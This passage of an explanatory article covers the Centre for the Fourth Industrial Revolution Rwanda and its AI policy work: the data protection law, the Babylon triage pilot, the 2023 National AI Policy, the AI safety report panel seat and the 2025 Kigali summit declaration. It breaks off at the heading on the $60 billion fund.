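# The Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution Rwanda and Kigali's AI policy work

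## How the centre was founded and what it did first, 2020 to 2022

The Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution Rwanda (C4IR Rwanda) is a policy centre in Kigali that works on rules for artificial intelligence and data. Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation (MINICT) hosts it in partnership with the World Economic Forum, the Geneva foundation known for its annual meeting in Davos. The partners signed their agreement in January 2020 and formally opened the centre on 31 March 2022. Between those dates, its staff worked on Rwanda's first data protection law and on a test of an AI tool for medical call centres. The centre later helped draft the National AI Policy of 2023. In June 2026, Rwanda's Cabinet approved a National AI Agency to coordinate AI development and governance.

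### The Forum's network of centres

The name comes from Klaus Schwab, the Forum's founder. At the launch, the Kigali centre's managing director, Crystal Rugege, credited him with coining "Fourth Industrial Revolution" in 2016, according to the Rwandan daily The New Times. The Forum uses the term for a fusion of technologies that blurs the lines between the physical, digital and biological spheres, according to Gulf News' *UAE agrees to open centre devoted to Fourth Industrial Revolution*. The definition is broad enough to cover most recent technology, and the Forum's centres have worked on drones, blockchain, self-driving vehicles and smart cities as well as AI.

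The World Economic Forum opened its first centre in San Francisco in March 2017, according to *South Africa and World Economic Forum announce intention to establish 4IR Affiliate* (2019), a notice from South Africa's Council for Scientific and Industrial Research. The Forum itself managed the centres in the United States, China, India and Japan, while "affiliate" centres elsewhere had local managers and priorities. The Forum now counts 24 centres in 18 countries, and the hosts listed in its *The Fourth Industrial Revolution Network 2024–2025 Impact Report* (2026) range from ministries to Imperial College London.

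A centre brings officials, companies, academics and civil society groups together to draft rules, finds a government or firm willing to try them, and shares the result with the other centres. C4IR South Africa's *C4IR SA Overview* (2021), a presentation to southern African officials, matched the kind of output to the maturity of the technology. While a technology is still changing, a centre writes white papers and voluntary guidelines. Once its uses are clearer, the centre can offer governance models and toolkits, such as requirements for public procurement. Where the law has a plain gap, it can draft a template for binding regulation.

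The state decides whether to enact that template, so the OECD's policy database classes the Rwandan initiative as non-binding in its entry *Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution (C4IR)* (2025). A centre's influence depends on whether a ministry, regulator or parliament takes up its drafts.

The network had already helped Rwanda design its performance-based drone regulation, which sets the safety result an operator must reach and lets the operator choose how to reach it. By January 2020 Rwanda had applied the policy for a year, according to the World Economic Forum's *More than 20 Governance Protocols Created or Piloted to Accelerate Impact* (2020). The Forum credited the regulation with helping the national drone delivery programme grow 200-fold, but did not compare this with what would have happened under other rules.

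### From Davos to the formal launch

The Forum announced the membership of Rwanda, Turkey and Brazil at Davos on 24 January 2020. It described the new affiliates as centres that host governments run. Paula Ingabire, Rwanda's ICT minister, said the country wanted to build its own capabilities in the new technologies.

The centre began work well before its opening ceremony. *Inside Rwanda's Centre for Fourth Industrial Revolution*, a New Times article republished by MINICT, was written while the data protection law was still a draft. Alain Ndayishimiye, then a project lead at the centre, told the paper that its two portfolios were AI and data policy, and gave the example of precision farming, in which soil sensors help a farmer decide when to plant. Ndayishimiye also spoke of attracting data-driven companies, and said that if a firm like Facebook made money by training its algorithms in Rwanda,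 the country "should be able to benefit from that". The centre was therefore expected from the start to promote these industries as well as reduce their risks.

President Paul Kagame presided over the centre's launch in Kigali on 31 March 2022. Schwab spoke by video and Børge Brende, the Forum's president, gave the keynote. The centre was small. The World Economic Forum's profile page, *C4IR Rwanda*, lists six staff: Rugege, Ndayishimiye (by then head of AI), a strategy lead, a business operations lead, a communications lead and an executive assistant. The profile describes the centre as a collaboration between the ministry and the Forum, and the OECD entry lists MINICT as the responsible organisation. Neither mentions a separate legal personality.

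Less is public about the centre's funding. The Forum's profile includes no budget. In South Africa, government and industry were to fund the centre's projects jointly, but Rwanda may not have followed that model. The Forum's 2026 report lists the Gates Foundation and GIZ FAIR Forward, the AI programme of Germany's development agency, among the Kigali centre's partners, without separating those who give money from those who give advice or data.

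South Africa had joined the network before Rwanda, and the Forum listed it as an existing affiliate in the announcement that welcomed Rwanda. Even so, the Forum's press release, *Rwanda Launches Centre for Fourth Industrial Revolution, Joins Global Network* (2022), called the Kigali centre the first in Africa. In the same release, Brende made the narrower claim that it was "the first centre to be formally launched in Africa". South Africa's science minister had addressed a breakfast in April 2019 to mark the setting up of an affiliate centre at the CSIR, which Engineering News' *Fourth Industrial Revolution Centre launched in South Africa* treated as a launch. CSIR's *Centre for Fourth Industrial Revolution South Africa* dates the council's role as host to 2021, under an affiliation agreement with the Forum.

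South Africa had a centre, but it was unfinished. In March 2021 C4IR South Africa was still settling its partnership terms, and in an agreement with the CSIR that year, the consultancy Deloitte promised to help develop it into a "fully-fledged" centre. Brende's version is therefore defensible if the 2019 breakfast does not count as a formal launch, but the press release's version is wrong. The confusion has persisted. After the Forum announced another South African centre in January 2025, the partnered article *This centre could revitalise SA manufacturing industry* (Cape Argus, 2025) presented the new centre as the country's first member of the network.

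### The data protection law

The centre's largest early claim concerns Law No. 058/2021 on personal data and privacy, which took effect on 15 October 2021. It was Rwanda's first data protection law, according to Hogan Lovells' *Key features of the new Rwandan data protection law*, and it applies even to organisations with no presence in the country if they process the data of people there.

An organisation that handles personal data must register with the supervisor. DataGuidance's summary also lists duties to appoint a data protection officer, assess the impact of risky processing and give notice of breaches, with administrative fines for violations. Organisations already operating had two years to comply, according to DLA Piper's *Data Protection in Rwanda*. Digital Policy Alert's *Implemented Law No. 058/2021 relating to the protection of personal data* states that personal data must stay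 on servers in Rwanda unless the organisation holds a registration certificate that allows storage abroad. Transfers out of the country need the supervisor's authorisation and safeguards, or must meet other specified conditions. These provisions are in some tension with the centre's aim, announced at its launch, of designing frameworks for moving data across borders.

The National Cyber Security Authority (NCSA) supervises data protection, handling complaints, investigating and imposing sanctions. It opened its data protection office on 31 March 2022, the day of the centre's launch, according to the office's *Who we are*. The office was still part of the NCSA in June 2026, when PwC's *Why data protection in Rwanda goes beyond registration* reported a surge in registrations.

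ARTICLE 19, an organisation that campaigns for freedom of expression, had objected to that arrangement while the law was still a bill. *Rwanda data protection bill must incorporate free speech safeguards*, its analysis of the text that the Chamber of Deputies adopted on 6 May 2021, argued that the NCSA lacked independence and that its founding law of 2017 gave it a purely cybersecurity mission. ARTICLE 19 asked for a stand-alone authority. It also wanted exemptions for journalism, academic work and the arts, because without them a newsroom would have to tell the NCSA what personal data it held and why, which could expose confidential sources. It was also worried about a clause that let courts close an offending organisation, even permanently.

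Despite the objections, the enacted law still designates the NCSA as supervisor. It gives the authority explicit data protection duties, which partly answers the complaint about its mandate. It does not address the complaint about independence, which matters most when the organisation under investigation is part of the state.

It is hard to establish how much of this law is the centre's work. The Forum's launch release credited the centre with "a leading role" in developing it. The earlier article on MINICT's site reported only that the centre said it had a role in the drafting. Ingabire's launch-day article, *How Rwanda can leverage the Fourth Industrial Revolution to strengthen post-COVID-19 resilience*, praised the law without attributing any of it to the centre. None of the three identifies a clause, a draft or a consultation that the centre supplied. Hogan Lovells places the adoption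 of a bill almost two years before October 2021, which would be around the time of the Davos agreement. If that is right, the centre could have helped to revise and promote the text but probably did not originate it. Some participation is likely, since the centre sits inside the ministry responsible for ICT, but the claim that it had a leading role rests on statements by the centre and its founders.

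### The Babylon triage pilot

The health pilot is better documented. It began with *Chatbots RESET* (2020), the World Economic Forum's framework for medical chatbots worldwide. RESET stands for reveal, escalate, substitute, explain and track. The framework has ten principles and 75 recommended actions, divided among developers, healthcare providers and regulators. It sorts chatbots into four types by risk, and the same action may be optional for the lowest type and required for the highest. A chatbot that gives out office hours is type I, one that checks symptoms without diagnosing is type II, one that diagnoses or recommends specific next steps is type III, and one that plans treatment is type IV.

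The Rwandan pilot took up three of the ten principles:

- Safety: the chatbot must not cause avoidable harm. Developers should build a reliable hand-off for cases where the AI fails, and providers should record its mistakes and train staff on when to intervene.
- Accountability: a named person or group must answer for the chatbot, and others must be able to audit its recommendations.
- Transparency: users must know at all times whether they are dealing with an AI, a human or both, and what the system cannot do.

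The company was Babylon, a British telemedicine firm that had traded in Rwanda as Babyl since 2017. Its British service used AI to assess patients. In Rwanda only about a tenth of people had smartphones, so Babyl worked over ordinary mobile phones and employed nurses to make the first assessment, as Amref's *A digital health service in Rwanda enables patients in remote areas* (2019) described. Babylon signed a ten-year partnership with the government in early 2020.

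The triage tool brought AI back into the service as an aid to the nurse. Babylon adapted it to Rwanda's languages, disease patterns and referral routes. During a call, the tool prompted the nurse with questions, collected the answers about symptoms and offered guidance on where to send the patient. According to Digital Health, if the patient needed a follow-up appointment, the information went to the doctor so that nobody had to ask for it again. The call centre handled over 4,000 consultations a day, according to the Forum's launch release, though this figure is the volume of the service and not the size of a study sample.

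Keeping a nurse on the line lowered the risk, because the nurse could overrule a bad suggestion, but it also complicated the transparency principle. *Chatbots RESET* defines users as the people who interact with the chatbot directly, who in this case were the nurses. Read literally, the principle gave callers no right to know that software was guiding the conversation.

HTN's *Report on chatbot triage tool in Rwanda released* (2022) dates the pilot to November 2021. The Forum and the centre published the results as a series of questions and answers with the service provider, according to the World Economic Forum's *Chatbots RESET Framework*, a summary of their report. The pilot was therefore a structured self-assessment, which could show whether Babylon had procedures for errors, audits and disclosure. It did not test whether nurses with the tool sent more patients to the right place, because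 the three principles covered did not include efficacy, which requires a chatbot to be verified for its stated purpose. The report nonetheless concluded that the experience reinforced the benefits of the framework, which the Forum itself had written. Rugege stressed that the tool would eventually be within reach of most of the population through community-based health insurance.

Babyl Rwanda's service stopped in September 2023, less than four years into the ten-year partnership. Its parent company, Babylon, lost $221.4 million in 2022, and two of Babylon's American subsidiaries had filed for bankruptcy by August 2023. Rwanda's health ministry was trying to protect patients' access to telemedicine, according to The EastAfrican's *UK firm Babylon's woes impact Rwandan healthcare* (2023). Babylon told staff by email that it would wind down Babyl Rwanda while it looked for a new owner, according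 to Telehealth and Telecare Aware's *Babylon Health files for US Chapter 7 bankruptcy*, which put the number of users at 2.8 million. None of the framework's ten principles deals with a supplier's solvency, although Rwandan patients lost the service because of its supplier's financial failure.

### Start-ups and the question of independence

The centre also signed a health memorandum alongside the launch, with the Novartis Foundation and Norrsken East Africa, to support their HealthTech Hub for start-ups. Digital Africa's *The Center for the Fourth Industrial Revolution-Rwanda (C4IR)* (2022) records the signing. The centre had already helped Insightiv, one of the hub's companies, to validate its AI radiology software with the Rwanda Biomedical Centre and to design a data-sharing framework for the validation. The memorandum was to extend policy advice and similar data governance pilots to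 the hub's 30 start-ups, according to The New Times.

The Italian outlet L'Indipendente raised a more general objection to partnerships of this kind. *Il Ruanda diventa il laboratorio del World Economic Forum in Africa* described Rwanda as about to become a laboratory for the Forum's ideology. The article offers little evidence of harm, but the ties it points to are real. A ministry hosts the centre, the head of state opened it, and the Forum supplied the network and the framework for its best-known pilot. Companies with an interest in the rules are also close to the centre. Before the pilot, Babyl's managing director, Shivon Byamukama, welcomed the centre because it was trying to create "an enabling environment for people like us".

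Ingabire, the minister, replied in an interview for launch day that the centre was a "do-tank" rather than a think-tank, gathering views from government, business and civil society and trying out rules in practice. The Forum's Saudi centre uses the same phrase. Her reply only partly answers the objection, which is about who decides, because wide consultation affects who is heard. The host minister was also the one speaking for the centre. The drone rules are a better defence, because they show that a body close to government can get its drafts adopted, which an outside critic often cannot. But such a body is poorly placed to criticise its host, for example over the NCSA's independence. An advisory board could offset this if it had outside members and real powers. Leonard Mungarulire is the only member named in the Forum's profile, which does not set out what the board may decide.

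## Drafting the 2023 National AI Policy and the tasks it gave the centre

Rwanda's Cabinet approved the National AI Policy, a five-year plan for developing and adopting AI that the centre had helped to draft, on 20 April 2023. Under the plan, the centre leads or shares responsibility for 19 of the 75 activities, mostly on data and on AI in private companies. By late 2026 the government had a data sharing policy and an AI office, but evidence of the centre's own part in the results was harder to find.

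### Who drafted it

Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation (MINICT) and RURA developed the policy with support from GIZ FAIR Forward, the centre and The Future Society, according to MINICT's *The National AI Policy of Rwanda* (2022). RURA, which regulates telecoms, energy, water and transport, also wrote the country's AI ethics guidelines.

GIZ ran FAIR Forward in seven countries from 2019 to 2026, with funding from Germany's development ministry. *FAIR Forward Impact Report and Replication Kit* (Dubey, Salvi and colleagues, 2026) lists three aims for the programme: opening up training data, building local technical skills and helping governments write AI policy. It counts the national AI strategies of Ghana, Kenya and Rwanda among the programme's results. The Future Society is a non-profit that researches and advises on AI governance. The credits do not specify what each of the three supporters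 did, so it is unclear who drafted which part.

The World Economic Forum has described the centre's role more generously than the official credits do. Its March 2022 launch release credited the centre with a leading role in "co-designing" the policy. A later Forum article, *Rwanda's AI strategy*, came closer to the official credits, calling the centre "a key contributor" that worked with MINICT and GIZ to fit international practice to Rwandan needs. The centre still has a stronger claim to credit for this policy than for the data protection law, because the ministry itself names the centre as a supporter.

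The drafters consulted over 120 people through eight workshops, eight surveys and interviews. In a diagnostic assessment of Rwanda's AI sector, they also identified the constraints that the recommendations were meant to address. The Forum mentions companies, government and academia among those who informed the policy, but doesn't mention civil society groups such as those that had objected to the data protection bill.

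The policy is dated April 2022, a year before Cabinet approved it. Soon after the approval, The New Times put the cost at $76.5 million over five years, of which the government had funded or budgeted at least $1.2 million, or about 1.6 per cent. Nearly all the money still had to be found. The government expected AI to be worth up to $589 million to Rwanda over the same period.

### Was it Africa's first?

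Mauritius published an AI strategy in 2018 and Egypt in 2021, before Rwanda's 2023 policy. CIO Africa's *Rwanda launches AI policy to drive economic growth* named both countries. Access Partnership's *Rwandan government approves National AI Policy* wrongly called Rwanda the first African country to design such a policy, and iAfrica repeated the error in 2026 with the qualifier "comprehensive".

Rwanda's AI policy is effectively a strategy. It has a vision, priorities, a timetable and lead bodies, and the OECD lists it in its database as Rwanda's national AI strategy, so distinguishing a "policy" from a "strategy" does not make the claim correct.

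Rwanda has a stronger claim to being first within its own region. The New Times' *How AI readiness places Rwanda on the continental pedestal* called the policy the first in the East African Community and the fourth in Africa, though its list omitted Egypt. Kenya launched its strategy in March 2025, and Tanzania and Uganda were still preparing theirs in July 2026, according to the *East African Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Outlook Report* (2026) by CIPIT, a technology law centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi.

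### What the policy contains

The policy has 14 recommendations in six priority areas. Three areas are "enablers", which supply the skills, computing power and data that AI development needs. Two are "accelerators", which encourage public bodies and companies to use AI. The sixth, ethics guidelines, is a "safeguard". The implementation plan breaks the recommendations into 75 activities, each with a lead body and a schedule within the five financial years from 2023/24 to 2027/28. The last activity is numbered 73 because the plan uses the numbers 49 and 50 twice.

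| Priority area | Kind of measure | Recommendations | Activities | Led or shared by the centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skills and AI literacy | Enabler | 4 | 21 | 0 |
| Infrastructure and computing | Enabler | 2 | 18 | 0 |
| Data | Enabler | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| AI in the public sector | Accelerator | 3 | 10 | 4 |
| AI in the private sector | Accelerator | 2 | 12 | 9 |
| Ethics guidelines | Safeguard | 2 | 7 | 0 |
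| Total | | 14 | 75 | 19 |

The skills measures range from AI modules in primary schools to a special visa for highly skilled foreigners. For infrastructure, the government planned to make cloud computing cheaper and to study whether Rwanda could host a very large data centre for the continent. To speed up adoption, it proposed procurement rules that local AI firms could more easily meet, a fund to share the risk of public-sector projects, and a presidential council on AI. The policy also names five sectors where the drafters expected AI to bring the most benefit: healthcare, banking and digital payments, e-commerce and trade, transport, and agriculture.

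RURA's guidelines are based on five principles familiar from medical ethics and its extension to AI. Victor Muvunyi, a senior technologist at MINICT, explained them to The New Times in June 2024. Beneficence means that a system should do people good, and non-maleficence means that it should not harm them. Autonomy means that humans should stay in control and not be manipulated. Justice covers bias and discrimination, and explicability means that developers should be open about how they build a system.

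To spread these principles, the plan called for RURA to run regulatory sandboxes, in which developers test a product under supervision. RURA and MINICT were to hold a yearly consultation and revise the guidelines every three years. Ministries were to make their digital offices responsible for AI ethics. The plan measures success by how many companies and public institutions use the guidelines, which suggests that following them is voluntary.

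The drafters proposed a Responsible AI Office inside MINICT to coordinate the lead bodies, represent Rwanda in international forums, and monitor and evaluate the policy.

### Data: the centre's largest public task

The centre had a role in six of the seven data activities. It was to work with MINICT to set up a taskforce of public bodies and companies that would write rules for sharing data. The two were also to plan a local data industry, starting with simple work such as labelling. The centre alone was to study whether a national data sharing platform was feasible and write procurement guidelines that rewarded suppliers for sharing data. It was also to run training and workshops with MINICT and the National Cyber Security Authority.

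The government's main achievement in this area is the National Data Sharing Policy, which Cabinet approved on 26 May 2025, according to The New Times' *Govt moves ahead with data sharing platform to go live in 2026*. The New Times' *Establishing data sharing protocol within government agencies* explained that the 2021 data protection law had made such a policy more urgent, because officials were unsure when they could share the public data they held. Under the policy, an agency applies for another agency's data, and the two sign an agreement. If the data is personal, they must also show a legal justification.

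Other organisations get the credit for this work. MINICT proposed the policy, and Cenfri, a development research organisation, drafted it under a programme called Rwanda Economy Digitalisation. According to Cenfri's *Introduction to the Rwanda National Data Sharing Policy* (2025), the government then divided the implementation between the National Institute of Statistics of Rwanda, which sets standards through a new Data Governance Unit, and the Rwanda Information Society Authority (RISA), the state's IT agency, which builds and runs the platform. The institute's *National Data Governance Framework* (2025), the rulebook that followed in November, acknowledges RISA, Cenfri and MINICT but not the centre. The centre may have contributed through its host ministry, but these credits don't show that it did.

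The 2025 policy is also narrower than the original task. It covers exchange between government agencies, whereas the taskforce was meant to include companies and write rules for them too. The November framework leaves out private data that the state does not manage. CIPIT reports an intention to include private organisations later.

Even within government, data sharing had barely begun by mid-2026. Maryse Gwiza, who leads the data governance project at the statistics institute, gave an interview in May for Cenfri's *What will determine the success of Rwanda's data governance push?* (2026). The unit was still defining quality standards, choosing cataloguing tools and working on the platform. Many institutions did not clearly know what datasets they held. Gwiza thought behaviour would be the hardest thing to change, because agencies were used to treating data as their own property, and expected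 the change to take three to five years.

Funding was more definite than in 2023. *Tech Hub Chronicles* (2025), from Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation, reported an investment of 10 billion Rwandan francs in common standards and safeguards. Developers were still waiting to benefit. *Techies decry barriers holding back Rwandan context AI*, in The New Times, reported their complaints, after the policy was in place, about a shortage of the machine-readable, cleaned and labelled data they need.

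### The readiness index and the national projects

The plan made the centre sole lead on an annual AI Readiness Index and Maturity Assessment Framework. MINICT had already released an AI readiness and maturity framework on 3 October 2022, more than six months before Cabinet approved the policy. The ministry developed it with the centre and with support from FAIR Forward, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Information Communication Technology and Innovation released AI readiness and maturity*.

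The framework sets indicators for each of the six priority areas and displays them on a dashboard, so officials and investors can follow Rwanda's progress. According to CIPIT's summary, the first findings were that Rwanda had too few people working in AI but that the number was rising. The framework recommended adding more data sources and training officials to draw conclusions from the dashboard.

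Officials were meant to apply the 2022 framework every year, but they do not seem to have done so. In July 2026 CIPIT looked for published results from successive assessments and found none. In March 2025 ICT minister Paula Ingabire had said that the government was "launching what we call an AI Maturity Index", according to The New Times' *What the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence means*. She wanted to develop it with other African countries and also to rank Rwanda's own public institutions. The index may have been a new version of the 2022 framework or a second instrument, but either way the government was apparently starting again after two and a half years.

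Rwanda came third in Africa in the 2023 Government AI Readiness Index, and the International Science Council (2026) attributes this result partly to its early adoption of a national policy. Foreign rankings like this one are poor evidence that the policy worked, because a country can score higher just by having a policy.

The centre's third large task, shared with MINICT, was to find projects that could show what AI was good for. They were to commission a forecast of AI's economic impact, set up a taskforce to choose five "National AI Projects" based on the forecast, and build a proof of concept for each. By March 2025 the government had announced an initiative to develop 50 AI applications in health, education, agriculture and public administration. The AI Scaling Hub, which the centre hosts, later took up projects in three of those fields. This work is similar in purpose to the 2023 task,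 but it does not follow the plan's sequence of forecast, selection and proof of concept.

### The Responsible AI Office

MINICT appears to have set up its AI office roughly on time. The drafters wanted it in the policy's first year, and Muvunyi told The New Times in June 2024 that the ministry had "established an AI office". CIPIT considers the office a strength that the other three countries in its review do not have in the same form. According to iAfrica, the office's responsibilities are to pass to the National AI Agency, which Cabinet approved in June 2026.

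There is less public record of the office's work on evaluation. OECD's *The National AI Policy* (2025), a database entry updated that December, states that an evaluation of the policy was planned but had not yet been done. By then the five-year plan was about half over. An evaluation could have shown what became of the centre's less visible tasks, such as its step-by-step AI guides for companies in each sector and its study of a fund to invest in start-ups. The arrangement was flawed in any case, because the office sat inside MINICT and would have been judging its own ministry's work.

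### German support after the drafting

FAIR Forward stayed in Rwanda after the policy was finished. In a note that discusses events of 2024, the French treasury (Direction générale du Trésor) still calls GIZ the main foreign partner in Rwandan AI. The programme also continued after March 2025, when Germany suspended new aid commitments to Rwanda and began to review existing ones because of Rwanda's support for the M23 rebels in eastern Congo. Dubey and colleagues count Rwanda among the programme's seven partner countries for the whole period to 2026, and list the centre, MINICT, RURA and RISA as partners.

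Germany therefore kept Rwanda in the programme. It is less certain whether Germany maintained the same level of work there after March 2025, because the partner list covers all seven years together and gives no amounts by country. FAIR Forward, which supported both the policy and the readiness framework, has now published its final results, so the centre can no longer count on its support.

### Skills before law

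Rwanda has no AI statute. allAfrica's *Rwanda's Skills-First Path to Ai Governance* (2026), a November opinion piece by Moses Mugisha, president of the Rwanda Law Student Forum, argues that the country now needs one. Mugisha accepts that the government was right to start with skills, and writes that the policy devoted "roughly 70 per cent of its substantive content" to them.

That figure is much too high on any count of the published plan, and Mugisha does not explain the calculation. Skills account for 4 of the 14 recommendations and 21 of the 75 activities, or 28 per cent of activities. Including ten activities elsewhere in the plan that consist mainly of training, workshops or studies of skills gaps raises the share to 41 per cent. Skills are the largest single area, which is enough for the argument, but the plan gives almost as many activities to infrastructure.

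Mugisha reports that the government reasoned Rwanda could not sustain an AI industry or manage the disruption from AI without its own experts in the technology. Mugisha argues that regulation also requires this expertise, because an official who cannot interpret a risk assessment or work out why a model behaved as it did cannot judge whether a company has met a standard of fairness or safety. A law passed before Rwanda has officials with these skills would go unenforced.

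There is some evidence that AI specialists are still scarce. Carl Mabuka, writing in allAfrica's *From Policy to People* (2026), described looking for someone in Kigali who could adapt a language model to Kinyarwanda, the national language. Mabuka could list only two people, and neither had time that year. This is one employer's experience, but it is hard to reconcile with Mugisha's statement that the skills-first approach has already "produced a capable workforce". Larger-scale training has begun at a more basic level. MIT RAISE's *In Rwanda, first round of National Day of AI training reaches 5000* describes a programme in which 150 master teachers, trained in July 2025, taught AI literacy to thousands of colleagues. The programme prepares teachers to help pupils use AI sensibly, rather than to do specialist work such as auditing medical software.

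Mugisha argues for an AI law because machines that use AI can injure people. Companies are collecting data in Rwanda to train humanoid robots, and dealers import cars with self-driving hardware that nobody has certified for local use. If a driver switched the feature on and hit someone, it would be unclear under Rwandan law who was liable. RURA's five principles would not help the victim, because they are policy commitments that create no legal duty. Mugisha proposes an AI Act that would turn the principles into enforceable standards for high-risk and physical AI, require continuous risk assessment, and give the new agency power to enforce the Act.

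The model is Article 9 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers to run a risk-management process throughout the life of a high-risk system. The Act gives deployers, the organisations that use a system, a separate and lighter set of duties, though Mugisha writes that Article 9 extends equivalent duties to them. Because Rwanda imports most of its AI, a direct copy of Article 9 would fall mainly on foreign providers, who are the hardest for a Rwandan regulator to reach.

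CIPIT points out that AI in Rwanda is already subject to the constitution's guarantees of equality and privacy, the data protection law and the 2016 law on information technology. A bank that trains a credit model on customers' records, for example, has legal duties over those records. Legal coverage is weakest for harms that have little to do with personal data, such as those caused by an AI-controlled robot or car.

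Kenya is also debating when to legislate on AI. Its Senate received an AI bill in February 2026, when the national strategy was less than a year old, and CIPIT reports disagreement over whether the law should have waited for the strategy to take effect. Rwanda has had longer to prepare, and it could start with narrower rules on certifying self-driving features and on liability for robots. These would cover the dangers that worry Mugisha most, and would give the country's few trained regulators far less work than a general AI Act would.

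## The Kigali summit of April 2025 and the centre's role in African and global AI talks

While Rwanda was carrying out its National AI Policy, the centre took on international work. From 2024 its managing director, Crystal Rugege, sat on the advisory panel of an international report on AI safety. In April 2025 the centre co-hosted a summit in Kigali that produced the Africa Declaration on AI, which 52 countries signed. The Declaration promised a $60 billion fund, which had no known contributors as of late 2026. It also endorsed an Africa AI Council. Smart Africa, a Kigali-based alliance of African states, named the council's members in November 2025.

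### The seat on the AI safety report's panel

In November 2023, governments at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, commissioned a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as chatbots that can do many kinds of task. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the review. The invited countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD each nominate a member of its Expert Advisory Panel, and Rwanda nominated Rugege.

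Rugege has been on the panel since the first version. The interim report of May 2024, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), listed Rugege under a "National Center for AI and Innovation Policy", apparently another name for the centre. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), used the centre's usual name. Rugege also contributed to the latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, published in February 2026.

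Panel members review a full draft of the report, as do senior advisers, companies and civil society groups, and the writers adopt the comments they think appropriate. According to Bengio and colleagues, the panel "provided technical feedback only" and endorses no particular policy. The original procedures, in *International scientific report on advanced AI safety* (2024), allowed the report to record dissenting views if the experts could not agree. According to the British government's list of panel members for the *International AI Safety Report*, members are also expected to promote the findings in their own countries.

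Rugege can therefore point out where the draft misjudges conditions in a country like Rwanda, but cannot block a finding or commit the government to anything. Only two other African countries, Kenya and Nigeria, have a seat. The seat has become less relevant to the centre's main work on data governance and AI adoption, because the 2026 edition covers only risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and leaves out privacy, bias and copyright, which the 2025 edition included. Bengio and colleagues estimate that AI adoption is below 10 per cent across much of Africa.

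### The summit

The centre and MINICT hosted the Global AI Summit on Africa at the Kigali Convention Centre on 3 and 4 April 2025, in collaboration with the World Economic Forum. The theme was "AI and Africa's Demographic Dividend: Reimagining Economic Opportunities for Africa's Workforce". A demographic dividend is the extra growth a country can achieve when a large share of its people are of working age.

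President Paul Kagame was on the programme for a panel with President Faure Gnassingbé of Togo and the heads of the African Union Commission and the UN's telecoms agency, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). The organisers also scheduled remarks by Bill Gates and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Other sessions dealt with data, health and farming. In *Key takeaways from the Global AI Summit on Africa*, written for the UN Development Programme (UNDP), Ochieng (2025) describes a session on AI safety where a UNDP specialist called for precautions suited to local conditions.

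It is unclear who paid for the summit. The centre's event page, C4IR Rwanda's *Global AI Summit on Africa 2025* (2025), gives no budget. It names the Mastercard Foundation as partner for a session on young people, and the Gates Foundation supported the launch of the Declaration, but neither contribution has a published value. The Rwandan state also promoted the event in the United States. Yorktown Solutions, an American firm, filed the event page with the US Justice Department as material it was distributing for the Rwanda Development Board, the state's investment agency.

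Reports of the summit's attendance differ. The centre's page appears to give more than 2,000 delegates, including more than 1,000 from abroad, though the layout of the surviving copy is scrambled. It also lists over 400 students and young innovators and at least 97 nationalities. The New Times reported over 1,000 government leaders, industry experts, entrepreneurs and academics. *Global AI Summit on Africa Concludes by Launching Africa's AI Council* (2025), from Ethiopia's news agency ENA, gave over 1,000 participants from 95 countries. The lower figure probably began as a count of international delegates, which reporters then applied to everyone.

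Several organisations timed announcements for the summit. The Gates Foundation signed an agreement with Rwanda to set up the AI Scaling Hub. Shortly before the summit, the African technology company Cassava announced a partnership with the chipmaker Nvidia to install AI computing in South Africa and later in four other countries. African Business' *Africa forges own AI path at Kigali summit* quoted Darlington Akogo, a Ghanaian health-AI founder who attended, as saying that participants identified computing as Africa's biggest challenge. In the same article, Menzi Ndhlovu, an analyst in Cape Town, doubted that Africa could focus on AI while it still lacked enough telephone and electricity infrastructure.

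### What the Declaration contains

The centre, Smart Africa and Qhala, a private Kenyan technology firm, prepared the Declaration. Omilana (2025), in *Historic Declaration On Artificial Intelligence Launched At Global AI Summit On Africa*, calls them the facilitators of an effort by more than 50 countries, but does not explain how they divided the work. Rugege presented the Declaration on the summit's last day. The centre's role is clearer here than in the data protection law, since it co-hosted the summit, helped to prepare the text and announced it.

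The text, as published in AI Expo Africa's *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), has seven areas of commitment:

- Talent: the signatories will develop AI teaching for young people, strengthen PhD programmes and teach the public about AI's benefits and risks. They also endorse an African AI Scientific Panel to promote research on what AI means for the continent.
- Data: they will create a framework for African open datasets and open AI models in fields such as health and agriculture, with common standards for formats, exchange and encryption.
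- Computing: they will build regional data centres, connect them through a fast continental network, and give universities and start-ups affordable access.
- Market: they will set up regional hubs to help African AI companies grow, favour African suppliers in procurement, and use the continent's free trade area to help products cross borders.
- Investment: a $60 billion Africa AI Fund will draw on public, private and philanthropic money.
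- Governance: they will support national AI policies that fit the African Union's AI strategy, a shared platform for policy tools, and rules for moving data between countries.
- Institutional cooperation: they endorse an Africa AI Council under Smart Africa's steering committee, which the African Union Commission and the ITU co-chair.

Some of this resembles the centre's existing work. Cross-border data flows had been one of its aims since its launch in 2022, and the Gates agreement gave Rwanda a scaling hub of its own. The most ambitious promises are about infrastructure and money, which the centre cannot supply. The signatories "shall" build computing infrastructure, but they only "support" and "promote" common approaches to governance, where the centre has the most experience.

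### Who signed, and what it binds them to

The Declaration has 54 signatories: 52 countries, the African Union and Smart Africa. Owili's report for Kenya's public broadcaster, *African countries agree on $60B AI development fund*, wrongly describes all 54 as African. Not all 55 members of the African Union endorsed the Declaration, unless the Union's signature counts for every member.

The missing members are the Democratic Republic of Congo (DRC), Tanzania and the Sahrawi Republic. Rwanda's support for the M23 rebels may explain the DRC's absence. Tanzania's absence is more surprising, because the centre's page lists the Tanzanian education minister among the speakers.

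The signatories made political commitments that are not legally binding. The text sets no deadlines, does not call for ratification by national parliaments and includes no penalty or review for a country that does nothing. Authorised ministers and officials signed, according to the text, but the public list names only countries and organisations, so it is hard to tell which ministry in each country is responsible for following up.

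The African Union already had a common position, the *Continental AI Strategy* (2024), which its Executive Council of member states' ministers adopted nine months before the summit. Like the Declaration, the strategy is not a treaty, but it came through the Union's regular decision-making, and OECD's *AI governance in Africa* treats it as the continent's overarching framework. The Declaration defers to the strategy on national policy and mainly adds a sum of money and support for new bodies.

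### The $60 billion fund

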